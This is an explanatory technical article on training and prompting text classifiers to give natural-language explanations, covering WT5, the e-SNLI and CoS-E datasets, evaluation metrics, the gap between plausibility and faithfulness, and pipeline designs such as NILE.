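# Generating natural-language explanations for text classifier predictions

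## What does it mean for a text classifier to explain itself in words?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, or labels. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort product reviews into positive and negative. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which usually output only a label, perhaps with a probability. An explanation is text that gives the reason for the label. A network can learn to produce explanations from examples written by people, and current language models will produce them on request. Many research papers call an explanation a "rationale".

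*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) uses a short film review labelled "negative", in which the reviewer saw a film with someone else "and we both thought the acting was terrible". An extractive explanation would copy a passage from the review, such as "the acting was terrible". A free-text explanation would be a new sentence, such as "Both viewers disliked the performances." Free text can add information that the input lacks, including false information.

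The gold label is the one human annotators assigned to a review, and developers treat it as the right answer in training and scoring. The predicted label is the one the classifier outputs. People who write explanations for a training set usually justify the gold label, but a trained classifier has to explain its own predictions, including the wrong ones.

Older neural classifiers typically end in a layer that assigns a score to each label. A text-to-text model instead takes in text and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so for the review above it writes "negative". It needs no extra components to give a reason, because it can continue writing after the label. Google first trained T5, a text-to-text model, on a large collection of unlabelled web text. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of examples of their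 task, such as reviews with their labels. Narang and colleagues fine-tuned T5 to write a label and then a reason, and named the result WT5.

### What a copied passage leaves out

Copying a passage from the text usually works for a film review, because reviewers tend to write down their reasons and a reader can easily check that the passage is there. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) surveys 65 datasets of human explanations and describes what researchers require of a copied passage. It should be short, and it should be sufficient, meaning that it supports the label without the rest of the text. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, meaning that it includes all the supporting evidence.

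Copying words from the input can't explain a prediction when the reason is common knowledge that the input doesn't state. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Narang and colleagues use the sentence "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence", where "they" means the city government. No words copied from the sentence give the reason, which is that a government may fear violence from protesters and that this is a familiar ground for refusing a permit.

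Explanations made of copied words also lose the relations between those words. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) point out in *e-SNLI* that if a classifier gives "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors" as its reason, a reader cannot tell whether it has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or whether it connected the mountain with being outdoors. Other labels depend on what the text does not contain. A comment counts as free of personal attacks because it contains no insult, and, as Wiegreffe and Marasović observe, an annotator cannot highlight something that is not there. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, conclude that extractive explanations necessarily fall short on tasks that require common sense or knowledge of the world. A free-text explanation can state the reasoning that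 copied words leave out.

### Four datasets and the people who explained them

Early work gathered explanations to build better classifiers. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) had annotators highlight the phrases that supported each review's label, because the label alone does not show which words justify it. Their program then looked for word weights that would predict the labels and also make the annotator's highlights likely. On new reviews it used only the part that predicts labels, so the finished classifier output no explanations. Annotators marked 5 to 11 passages per review and took only about twice as long as they did for a label alone.

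In the Movie Reviews dataset, a single annotator highlighted phrases that support the label in 1,800 of the 2,000 reviews. In a review of the Sylvester Stallone film *The Specialist*, for example, phrases such as "a totally dull story" support the label "negative". The annotator did not highlight every supporting phrase, though. For *ERASER*, a benchmark that puts seven datasets into a common format, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) had people go back over some of the reviews and mark every supporting phrase. Highlights cover about 7.5 percent of the text in the ordinary validation reviews and 19 percent in the exhaustively marked ones. A model can therefore lose points for copying a good supporting phrase that the first annotator missed.

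Ten years after Zaidan and Eisner, Camburu and colleagues trained networks to write their own reasons. Their dataset, e-SNLI, adds free-text explanations to SNLI, a Stanford dataset for natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). In one pair, the premise describes an adult in black holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away "empty-handed". The gold label is "contradiction", and the annotator wrote: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

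About 6,300 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote these explanations. They saw the gold label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. They were also told to write explanations that would make sense to someone who had not read the pair. The training set has about 549,000 examples with one explanation each, and the validation and test examples have three each.

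Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62 percent. The rate for entailment was 19.55 percent, partly because workers often justified only one part of the hypothesis. Workers also fell back on formulas such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers searched for these and had workers redo 11 percent of the explanations, but the final set still largely follows 28 templates, each tied to one label. Wiegreffe and Marasović do not consider this a defect in itself, since explanations of entailment or contradiction may be regular by nature. But because of this regularity, a network that read only the explanation picked the right label 96.83 percent of the time.

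A year later, *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, which adds explanations to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation for "have fun" is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Rajani and colleagues hoped that such text would help a classifier answer the questions. They trained one language model to generate explanations and a second model to choose an answer from the question and the generated explanation. This method reached about 65 percent accuracy on the first version of the questions, ten points above the previous best. On a harder version, with five choices instead of three, it did slightly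 worse than a model without explanations.

The quality of CoS-E is poor. One Mechanical Turk worker explained each question, and the automatic checks required only that the worker highlight something, write at least four words, and do more than copy the question or a choice. Narang and colleagues found a question about what little Sarah thought boys had, with the answer "cooties" and the explanation "american horror comedy film directed". Another question, about what one fills with ink to print, has the answer "printer" and the explanation "health complications". The sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" (sic) appears as the explanation for 529 different questions, and according to Wiegreffe and Marasović this was probably the work of a single annotator. Rajani and colleagues acknowledged the noise but judged the data good enough to train a language model on.

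The fourth dataset, MultiRC, tests reading comprehension. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, had crowdworkers write roughly 6,000 questions that a reader can answer only by combining several sentences of a passage. In the classification version, the model reads the passage, a question and one candidate answer, and labels the answer true or false. For example, one passage describes a farm field in central Illinois so flat that a grain silo 20 miles away is visible. For the question "In what part of Illinois might one see such a silo?", the candidate answer "Northern Illinois" is false.

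The explanations in MultiRC are highlighted sentences, which the dataset's builders originally collected to check that each question required several sentences to answer. The highlights are tied to the question rather than the candidate answer, so a true answer and a false one come with the same "explanation".

Narang and colleagues tested human explanations from all four datasets in the same way. For 100 examples from each dataset, five Mechanical Turk raters judged whether the explanation supported the label, and the explanation passed if most of them said it did.

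| Dataset | Labels | Training examples | Form of explanation | Human explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | entailment, neutral, contradiction | about 549,000 | free text | 78% |
| CoS-E | one of 3 or 5 answers | 7,610 or 9,741, by version | free text (highlights also exist) | 16% |
| Movie Reviews | positive, negative | 1,600 | copied phrases | 99% |
| MultiRC | true, false | 24,029 | copied sentences | 51% |

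The MultiRC figure probably understates how useful the highlights are, because raters saw only one highlighted passage at a time and answering the questions requires several. This limitation does not apply to CoS-E.

### A convincing reason and a true one

A rater in that test could judge whether an explanation made a good case for the label, which is different from whether the explanation was true of the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers do harm by conflating the two. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction.

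An explanation can sound right and still misdescribe how the classifier chose its label. Suppose an NLI classifier outputs "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping", whatever the premise. Given the premise "A man is chopping wood" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping", it correctly outputs "contradiction" and adds, "A man cannot chop wood while he is asleep." Any rater would accept that explanation, but it is false as an account of the classifier, which would have output the same label if the premise had said the man was asleep.

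Such shortcuts are a known problem in SNLI. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier findings that "nobody" and "sleeping" appeared mostly in contradicting hypotheses, and that a classifier could get 67 percent of the labels right without seeing the premise. They hoped that explanations would be harder to fake. In their own test, a network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but earned credit for fewer than 7 of 100 explanations. So a shortcut that is good enough for the label will rarely produce a good explanation by itself. This offers little reassurance about the classifier in the example, because it reads both sentences and can take the label from the shortcut and the wording of its reason from the premise.

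Training on human explanations does little to prevent this. The annotators were explaining why the gold label is right, and they knew nothing about the model that would later learn from them. Jacovi and Goldberg say that plausibility is the dominant property of a text generator trained this way and that its faithfulness is not guaranteed. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and takes that reason to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because its persuasiveness misleads the judge.

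People cannot detect an unfaithful explanation just by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that if people understood how the model had reached its prediction, they would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure only plausibility, and a test of faithfulness has to examine the classifier's behaviour, for instance by changing the input and checking whether the label changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies what the model did and so loses something.

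### BLEU and token F1

Human ratings are slow to collect, so papers often report an automatic score as well. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, reflects how many of the short word sequences in a generated explanation also occur in a human-written one. It runs from 0 to 100. An explanation that makes the right point in different words scores low.

Human explanations of the same example often get low BLEU scores when compared with each other. Camburu and colleagues scored the third human explanation of each e-SNLI test pair against the first two and got a BLEU score of only 22.51. Narang and colleagues wrote their own explanations for some CoS-E examples, and these scored 0.51 against the dataset's explanations, largely because the dataset's are so bad. Wiegreffe and colleagues don't report BLEU because, they say, it measures neither plausibility nor faithfulness.

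The usual score for copied passages is token F1, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the model's copied tokens that the annotator also marked, and recall *R* is the share of the annotator's marked tokens that the model copied. If the model copies "the acting was terrible" and the annotator marked only "terrible", precision is 1/4, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.4.

Both scores compare the explanation with what an annotator produced, without examining how the classifier works. The sentence about the man chopping wood could earn the same high BLEU score whether or not the word "sleeping" had decided the label.

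## How is a text-to-text model trained to give a label and a reason?

Narang and colleagues trained T5 to explain its labels by changing only the training text, keeping the network and training procedure the same. T5 already used task prefixes, which are words at the start of an input that specify the task. For example, with the prefix "sentiment:" before a film review, the model should produce "positive" or "negative". When a training example came with a human explanation, the researchers put "explain" in front of the prefix. They also added "explanation:" and the human explanation after the label in the target, which is the text the model learns to write. When an example had only a label, they left out both additions.

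| Training example | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Review with an explanation | explain sentiment: I went to see this movie with my husband […] the acting was terrible! | negative explanation: the acting was terrible |
| Review with a label only | sentiment: I went to see this movie with my husband […] the acting was terrible! | negative |
| Sentence pair with an explanation | explain nli hypothesis: The man is sleeping premise: A man is chopping wood | contradiction explanation: A man cannot chop wood while he is asleep. |
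| Sentence pair with a label only | nli hypothesis: The man is sleeping premise: A man is chopping wood | contradiction |

Developers can train one model on a mixture of all these. Users can then add "explain" to the input to get a label with a reason, or leave it out to get only the label. The mixture also lets developers use a dataset with few or no explanations, as long as the model learns what "explain" means from other examples.

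### What the training objective rewards

Call the input *x*, including its prefix, and call the tokens of the target *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. For each training example, fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights to increase this sum:

log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the input and the correct tokens so far. Adding logs amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the whole sum is the log-probability of the target. Because the label comes first, that probability splits into two factors:

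*p*(label, explanation | input) = *p*(label | input) × *p*(explanation | input, label)

An ordinary classifier learns *p*(label | input). A model that also gives a reason learns a second factor, *p*(explanation | input, label). Training rewards it for writing what an annotator wrote about that input and label, but doesn't compare the explanation with how the network arrived at the label. A model that outputs "contradiction" whenever it reads "sleeping" still gets full credit for a sentence about a man chopping wood if an annotator wrote that sentence.

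The model writes the label before the explanation, so the explanation cannot change the label. Learning to explain can still affect how the model labels other inputs, but only through the weights that produce both. The explanation depends on the label, because the model generates each word based on the text so far. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish whether a prediction depends on the generated reasoning from whether the explanation accurately describes how the model decided. An explanation written after the label might still be accurate, even though the prediction did not depend on it.

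Training also differs from use in the label that comes before the explanation. During training it is always the gold label, whereas in use it is the label the model has just predicted. So when the model mislabels a review, it has to continue from a combination of input and label that was rare in its training data, occurring only where an annotator made a mistake.

The explanation also contributes most of the terms in the loss, which is the sum above with its sign reversed. Suppose the target is "contradiction explanation: A man cannot chop wood while he is asleep." and each word or punctuation mark is one token. (T5 splits some words into pieces, but that doesn't matter much here.) The loss then has 14 terms: 1 for the label, 2 for "explanation:", 10 for the reason with its full stop, and 1 for the marker that ends the text.

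The label usually makes up an even smaller share of the loss than of the tokens, because a label is easier to predict than someone's exact wording. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and each of the reason's ten tokens a probability of 0.5. The label then adds about 0.1 to the loss and the reason adds about 6.9. Training on such an example therefore changes the weights mostly to fit the annotator's wording.

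This doesn't necessarily make the labels less accurate. Narang and colleagues trained each model until it began to overfit, then kept the saved version with the highest label accuracy on held-out examples, without considering the quality of its explanations.

### Copied passages

Movie Reviews and MultiRC have highlighted passages instead of free-text explanations. For such data, other systems predict which positions in the input to highlight, which does not require generating text. WT5 writes the passages out word by word, like any other explanation. Each passage gets its own "explanation:", so the target for the review of *The Specialist* might be "negative explanation: a totally dull story explanation: a sappy script".

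A separate program then searches the input for each generated passage. If it finds the passage, it records the position, which is needed to compute token F1. Otherwise, it ignores the passage. Narang and colleagues report that the model rarely generated passages that were missing from the input, although nothing forces it to copy exactly. Matching guarantees that the remaining passages appear in the review, but it can't show whether they had anything to do with the label.

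Copying out many passages seems harder to learn than writing one free-text sentence. When there were few explanations to train on, the copied passages got worse much faster than the free-text explanations.

### How Narang and colleagues tested WT5

WT5-Base and WT5-11B are fine-tuned versions of T5 with about 220 million and 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights), respectively. Both use greedy decoding, which outputs the most probable next token at each step. They generate the label first and then the explanation, without revising either. The resulting explanation is not always the most probable one as a whole.

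For human ratings, the researchers repeated the test they had used on the datasets' own explanations, but showed raters the model's label and explanation instead. Five people rated each of 100 examples, and the researchers took the majority vote. The examples came in batches of ten, and each batch included an extra question whose answer the researchers knew. If a rater got that question wrong or skipped anything, the researchers threw out the batch and had it rated again.

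| Dataset | Label score: WT5-11B | Label score: previous best | Match with annotators: WT5-11B | Match with annotators: people | Rated correct: WT5-11B | Rated correct: human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 92.3 | 91.6 | 33.7 | 22.5 | 90% | 78% |
| CoS-E | 82.7 | 83.7 | 5.17 | 0.51 | 30% | 16% |
| Movie Reviews | 99.0 | 92.2 | 31.5 | 29.1 | 94% | 99% |
| MultiRC | 86.6 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 51.8 | 50% | 51% |

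The label score is accuracy, except on MultiRC, where it is F1 over the candidate answers. The match with annotators is measured by BLEU for e-SNLI and CoS-E, and by token F1 (0 to 100) for the other two. The jump in accuracy on Movie Reviews looks larger than it was because the earlier figure dates from 2008, and DeYoung and colleagues had since reported an F1 score of 97.4 on the same task.

WT5-11B labels about as well as the best earlier models, and on three of the four datasets raters accepted its explanations about as often as human ones, or more often. But the samples were small, with 100 examples on each side. The gaps of 12 points on e-SNLI and 14 on CoS-E are a little over twice their standard error, so they are probably real but could easily be half that size. The gap on Movie Reviews is six failures against one, and the one-point difference on MultiRC is well within sampling error.

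The form showed raters one MultiRC highlight at a time. It also told them to search the passage instead of reading it all, which probably lowered the MultiRC ratings further. Only 30 percent of the model's explanations on CoS-E passed, although that is nearly double the figure for human explanations.

Model size mattered much more for some tasks than for others. WT5-Base got 90.9 percent of the e-SNLI labels right and a BLEU score of 32.4, close to the results of WT5-11B, a model fifty times its size. On CoS-E, which tests everyday knowledge, WT5-Base got 59.4 percent of the answers right, compared with 82.7 percent for WT5-11B. The researchers did not collect human ratings for the smaller model.

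### How a model can outscore people on BLEU

WT5-11B scores 33.7 BLEU on e-SNLI, well above the human score of 22.5. BLEU measures only how closely an explanation matches the annotators' wording, so the higher score doesn't show that the model explains better than people do. Narang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model having learned "spurious characteristics" of each dataset's explanations.

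Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word, probably helps here. An annotator's sentence will overlap well only with sentences by people who have similar habits of phrasing. A model trained on about 549,000 explanations can learn the most common phrasing, and greedy decoding will tend to produce it. For a person about to bowl who is supposedly napping on a couch, WT5-11B wrote that a person cannot be doing both "at the same time". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes an e-SNLI example of the same form, in which a sleeping woman who gives a shushing sign cannot be "giving a sign and asleep at the same time".

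The difference between imitating annotators and giving good explanations is clearest on MultiRC. WT5-11B matched the annotators' highlights far better than the researchers' own highlights did, with a token F1 of 76.9 against 51.8. The model had learned which sentences these annotators tended to mark, but raters accepted its passages no more often than the annotators' own.

On e-SNLI the model did better on the ratings too, so imitation of style can't fully explain its results there. Camburu and colleagues found errors in almost a tenth of the human explanations they checked. The model may have done better because it writes what most annotators would write, which makes it less likely to repeat one person's careless mistakes. The same may be true on CoS-E, where many of the human explanations are nonsense.

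None of these scores measures faithfulness, as Narang and colleagues acknowledge. They call their method "only a surface-level improvement of interpretability" and warn that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". That warning follows from the training objective, which rewards only resemblance to an annotator's text.

### What later systems kept

In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) kept the basic format, with "explain" at the start of the input, but replaced "explanation:" with "because" so that the output reads as a sentence. When asked which of two statements is more nonsensical, the model should write something like "choice2 because a mop is too large to clean the stove".

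The researchers trained on only 48 examples at a time, so the exact wording of the examples made a large difference. T5's initial training had included some labelled tasks, each with a fixed format, and the researchers reasoned that new examples should resemble something the model had already learned. They tried formats based on filling in blanks, on T5's earlier tasks, and on questions. For the questions, they used UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on many question-answering datasets.

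The question format had the best average accuracy over four tasks, 62.8 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for formats borrowed from T5's earlier tasks and 54.1 percent for filling in blanks. On e-SNLI, however, T5's own NLI format was the most accurate, at 79.2 percent. UnifiedQA's accuracy on questions about e-SNLI pairs was 75.0 percent when the input included the words "premise:" and "hypothesis:" and 40.7 percent without them, not far above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. A model trained on half a million examples can presumably learn which sentence is which without those words, but 48 examples are too few.

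Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023), in *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, used the WT5 method to train a classifier to detect whether a Reddit post contains evidence of a symptom of depression, such as poor sleep or self-dislike. The input begins "explain symptom post:". For positive posts, the target is "positive" followed by one or more passages copied from the post, each after its own "explanation:". Negative posts get no explanation, because the only explanation would be that the evidence is missing. The researchers chose copied passages partly to reduce the risk that the model would generate false claims about someone's mental health.

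They fine-tuned T5-Large, which is between the two WT5 models in size, on 886 positive posts and 886 control posts. On the combined test set, it reached an F1 score of 0.95 for the labels and a token F1 of 0.50 for the passages. Two psychologists and a speech therapist judged 209 of its explanations and found 73, 53 and 77 percent relevant to a symptom. At least two of the three judged 154 explanations, or 74 percent, relevant. These figures are somewhat generous because a post with several passages counted as relevant if one of them was.

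Bao and colleagues also tried chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They told these models to act as an expert annotator, listed the symptoms, and asked for a decision followed by one excerpt from the post, in separate labelled fields. The prompt included 30 positive and 30 control posts as examples. GPT-3.5 came close to the fine-tuned model on labels, with an F1 score of 0.91, but its token F1 for the excerpts was only 0.19.

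That does not prove that GPT-3.5's explanations were much worse. The fine-tuned model had learned from hundreds of passages what these annotators tended to mark, and WT5 had the same advantage on MultiRC. The experts also rated only the fine-tuned model. GPT-3.5 copied accurately, and its excerpt failed to match the post exactly in only 1.5 percent of cases.

By 2025 the original strings were still in use. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, trained T5-Large with "explain nli hypothesis: … premise: …" as the input and a label, "explanation:" and a reason as the output. For the newer OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they switched to JSON, a format of named fields that other programs can read easily. The output for the man chopping wood would be:

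`{"relationship": "contradiction", "explanation": "A man cannot chop wood while he is asleep."}`

The label comes before the reason, as in WT5. The larger model was fine-tuned differently, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the model's 7 billion weights.

Both formats need a rule for outputs that don't follow the template. For T5, Yang and colleagues take the first token as the label and look for the marker "explanation:". If it is missing, they treat everything after the first word as the explanation. For OLMo, they look for the two field names and record neither a label nor an explanation if they can't find them. A formatting error therefore has little effect on a T5 model's result, but it can prevent a correct OLMo answer from being recorded. OLMo also needed more training examples. It failed to learn the task with only one or two per label, and the researchers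 dropped those settings.

### Asking an instruction-following model

Most language models now go through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests. A developer can describe the categories to such a model in ordinary language and ask for a label and a reason, without fine-tuning it on explanations. Siegel and colleagues note that an instruction-tuned model can write coherent explanations without the example explanations that other models need in the prompt.

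They tested 41 instruction-tuned models with prompts that contained ten solved examples. Some prompts included explanations for these examples, and others gave only the answers. They also varied the order of the label and the reason, and the requested length, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". WT5's training data fixed all of these choices, but users of an instruction-tuned model can change them by editing the prompt.

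A developer can also ask for the reason in a narrower form. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) prompts the model, in the same session as the classification, to list the input words that mattered most to its prediction, to black out those words, or to edit the text so that the label would change. These answers are easier to check than a free-text reason because a researcher can run the edited text through the classifier and see whether the label changes.

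OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open model for content moderation that classifies text according to a written policy the user supplies in the prompt. The guide recommends asking the model to "decide, then justify briefly", in one or two sentences or a few bullet points. The suggested JSON output lists the decision, the policy rules that apply, a confidence level and a "rationale", in that order. In the guide's example, the rationale is that the content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing.

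The model writes separate reasoning about the policy before the label and rationale, so the probability of the whole output is *p*(reasoning | input) × *p*(label | input, reasoning) × *p*(rationale | input, reasoning, label). The reasoning can influence the label, while the rationale comes after the label, as a WT5 explanation does. A good rationale might summarize the reasoning, but the format doesn't guarantee this.

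OpenAI also tells developers that requiring a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, though its guide gives no measurements to support this. But it warns that a conventional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on the task it was trained for, and will be faster and cheaper. OpenAI itself uses small classifiers to choose which content to send to the larger model.

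Other current prompts have the model write its reason before the label. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) uses one prompt that asks for "REASONING" and then "LABEL", and another that asks for the label alone. The tasks include using reviewers' comments to predict whether a conference accepted a paper, and using a discharge summary to predict whether a patient returned to hospital.

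Asking a model for a reason can change the label it gives. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which asking for explanations made predictions less accurate, and argues that a faithful explanation requires keeping the decision separate from the writing of the explanation. WT5 has the same weakness on a small scale. The word "explain" is part of the input, and nothing in the training objective forces the model to give a review the same label with and without it. If a developer normally runs the classifier without "explain" and adds the word only when a user asks for a reason, the model could give a reason for a different label. The developer could catch this by comparing the two labels before showing the explanation.

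## Should the explanation come before the label, after it, or from a separate model?

WT5 uses one model to write the label and then the explanation. A developer could instead have the model write the explanation first, or train one model to explain and another to classify. This choice determines whether the explanation can influence the label, and whether the model already has a label to justify when it starts explaining.

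*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared four designs built from T5-Base, the T5 size used for WT5-Base. In the design names, MT ("multi-task") means one model predicts the label and writes the explanation, and ST ("serial-task") means one model writes explanations for a second model to read. RE ("reasoning") means the model writes the explanation from the input alone, and RA ("rationalizing") means it also reads a label. The input is *x*, the label is *y*, the explanation is *e*, and the possible labels are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on.

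- MT-RE: *p*(*y* | *x*) and *p*(*e* | *x*). One model predicts the label and writes the explanation, each from the input alone.
- MT-RA: *p*(*y* | *x*), then *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*). One model predicts the label, then writes an explanation from the input and that label.
- ST-RE: *p*(*e* | *x*), then *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*). One model writes an explanation, and another predicts the label from the input and the explanation.
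- ST-RA: *p*(*e*ᵢ | *x*, *a*ᵢ) for every possible label, then a choice among the labels. One model writes an explanation for each label, and another scores each label together with its explanation.

MT-RA splits the problem the same way WT5 does, and ST-RE is the method Rajani and colleagues used on CoS-E. Unlike WT5, the two MT designs treat the label and the explanation as separate requests, each with its own prefix. The training loss for the MT designs is α × (label loss) + (1 − α) × (explanation loss), and Hase and colleagues chose α = 0.5. This gives the label its own weight in the loss, whereas in WT5 the label is one token among a dozen or more.

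### One sentence pair in all four designs

In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a child reaching up to touch the propeller of a parked plane, and the hypothesis is "A child is playing with a ball." The gold label is "contradiction". In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) ran a system similar to ST-RA on this pair, and it produced the explanations used here.

An MT-RE model gets two requests. It might answer the first with "contradiction" and the second with "A child cannot touch the propeller of a plane while playing with a ball." But the second request doesn't contain the first answer, so the model could equally well write an explanation for "neutral". In MT-RA, the second request contains "contradiction", and the model will probably write an explanation that supports that label whether or not it is correct.

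In ST-RE, one model first generates the sentence about the propeller. A second model takes that sentence and the pair as input and outputs "contradiction". If the sentence had supported "neutral", the second model could have output "neutral" or a different label.

ST-RA starts with three explanations. The one for "entailment" is "A propeller is a type of ball." The one for "contradiction" is the sentence above, and the one for "neutral" is that touching a propeller doesn't mean the child is playing with a ball. The second model then reads the pair three times, each time with a different explanation, and gives the matching label a probability. Because these probabilities come from three different inputs, they need not add up to 1, so Hase and colleagues rescale them:

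*p*(*a*ᵢ) = *p*(*a*ᵢ | *x*, *e*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *p*(*a*ⱼ | *x*, *e*ⱼ)

If the second model gives "entailment" 0.1, "neutral" 0.3 and "contradiction" 0.8, the sum is 1.2 and the final probabilities are about 0.08, 0.25 and 0.67.

The four designs labelled about equally well, but the RA explanations were more helpful to an observer predicting the model's output. The number of explanations ST-RA generates grows with the number of labels, which is manageable with three labels but probably not with a hundred.

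### The case for a pipeline

In the MT designs, the explanation cannot affect the label. In the ST designs it can, but the second model also reads the input and may ignore the explanation. One of Kumar and Talukdar's classifiers, which read the sentence pair and all three explanations as a single text, ignored the explanations almost entirely. Deleting them lowered its accuracy only from 91.7 to 91.2 percent.

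A strict pipeline prevents this by giving the second model only the explanation. The first model computes *p*(*e* | *x*) and the second computes *p*(*y* | *e*). Anything in the input that affects the label has to pass through the explanation, where a person can read it. Researchers call such systems "faithful by construction", and Camburu and colleagues built one for e-SNLI.

The guarantee covers only the second step. Suppose the first model writes that a man cannot chop wood while asleep, and does so because the hypothesis contains "sleeping". The label then depends on that sentence, but the sentence came from the same shortcut as before.

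Kumar and Talukdar argue that a model can't write an explanation of the correct label without first working out what that label is. Explanations in e-SNLI follow templates tied to particular labels, so the second model only has to recognise the template. On this view, the first model has already chosen the label and conveys it through the phrasing of the explanation, so the explanation reflects the actual decision no better than one written afterwards.

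Wiegreffe and colleagues tested how well a model trained without labels can infer them. They trained one T5-Base model to write explanations from the input alone, and a joint model to write a label and then an explanation, as WT5 does. They also trained a classifier to predict the gold label from human explanations without the input, although for CoS-E it also received the answer choices. They then gave this classifier explanations from each source.

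| What the classifier reads | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations from the model with no label training | 89.1% | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Explanations from the joint model | 90.5% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| Human explanations | 97.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| Human explanations and the input (a separately trained classifier) | 98.7% | 90.4% | 80.8% |

On both versions of CoS-E, the joint model's explanations pointed to the right answer about 8 points more often. The gap on e-SNLI was only 1.4 points. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that e-SNLI's half a million examples with three labels are enough for a model to learn from the explanations alone what distinguishes the labels. CoS-E v1.0 has almost as many different answer choices (6,387) as training questions, so a model is trained on each answer about once.

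This supports the claim that the first model has to find the label before it can explain it, but it doesn't show that the joint model's explanations are more faithful. The joint model writes its answer before its explanation, so it can repeat the answer in the explanation. Its labels on CoS-E v1.0 were right 64.8 percent of the time, so the classifier recovered nearly all of that accuracy from the explanations. The first row of the table is also the accuracy of the complete pipeline, which labels less accurately than the joint model despite using twice as many parameters.

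### Is an explanation enough by itself?

A strict pipeline also relies on the explanation being enough to predict the label. This is reasonable for passages copied from a film review, but free-text explanations are often written for readers who also have the question. The CoS-E explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" leaves out that the question is about what people are trying to do. A classifier that reads only this sentence has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without the question. It may well pick "have fun" because of the words "good time", but then it is matching phrases instead of answering the question.

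The last two rows of the table show how much the explanations leave out. When Wiegreffe and colleagues added the question to human explanations, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on CoS-E v1.0 and by 12.2 points on v1.11. On e-SNLI, adding the sentence pair raised it by only 1.1 points. Because humans wrote these explanations, the gains can't result from a poor generator.

The 12.2-point gain probably overstates how much a good explanation leaves out. Hase and colleagues note that about a fifth of the explanations in v1.11 are duplicates unrelated to their questions. A classifier that has the question can ignore a duplicate such as "rivers flow trough valleys" and still answer, while one that has only the explanation can't. Version 1.0 has better explanations, so its 5.6-point gain is a fairer estimate.

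The small gain on e-SNLI probably comes from both the templates and the instruction to write explanations that make sense without the pair. Even so, some of these explanations don't determine a label. "A woman is not a person" could accompany "entailment" or "contradiction", depending on the pair.

So sufficiency depends on the task and the instructions to annotators, and developers can't assume that free-text explanations are generally sufficient. A classifier that receives only the explanation loses information needed to predict the label, but giving it the input as well lets it predict the label without using the explanation.

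### NILE: one explanation for every label

NILE gives the classifier both the input and the explanations, and is designed to keep it from bypassing the explanations. Kumar and Talukdar trained three copies of the language model GPT-2, one each on explanations of entailment, contradiction and neutral. Each copy generates an explanation for its own label whatever the sentence pair, so none has to predict the right label first. RoBERTa, a network often used for classification, then takes the pair and the explanations as input and scores each label. The explanation for the highest-scoring label becomes the explanation of the prediction.

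In the simplest version, RoBERTa scores each explanation separately. Another version also treats a bad explanation for one label as evidence for the opposite label. For example, if the best explanation for entailment is "A dog is a cat", the pair is probably a contradiction.

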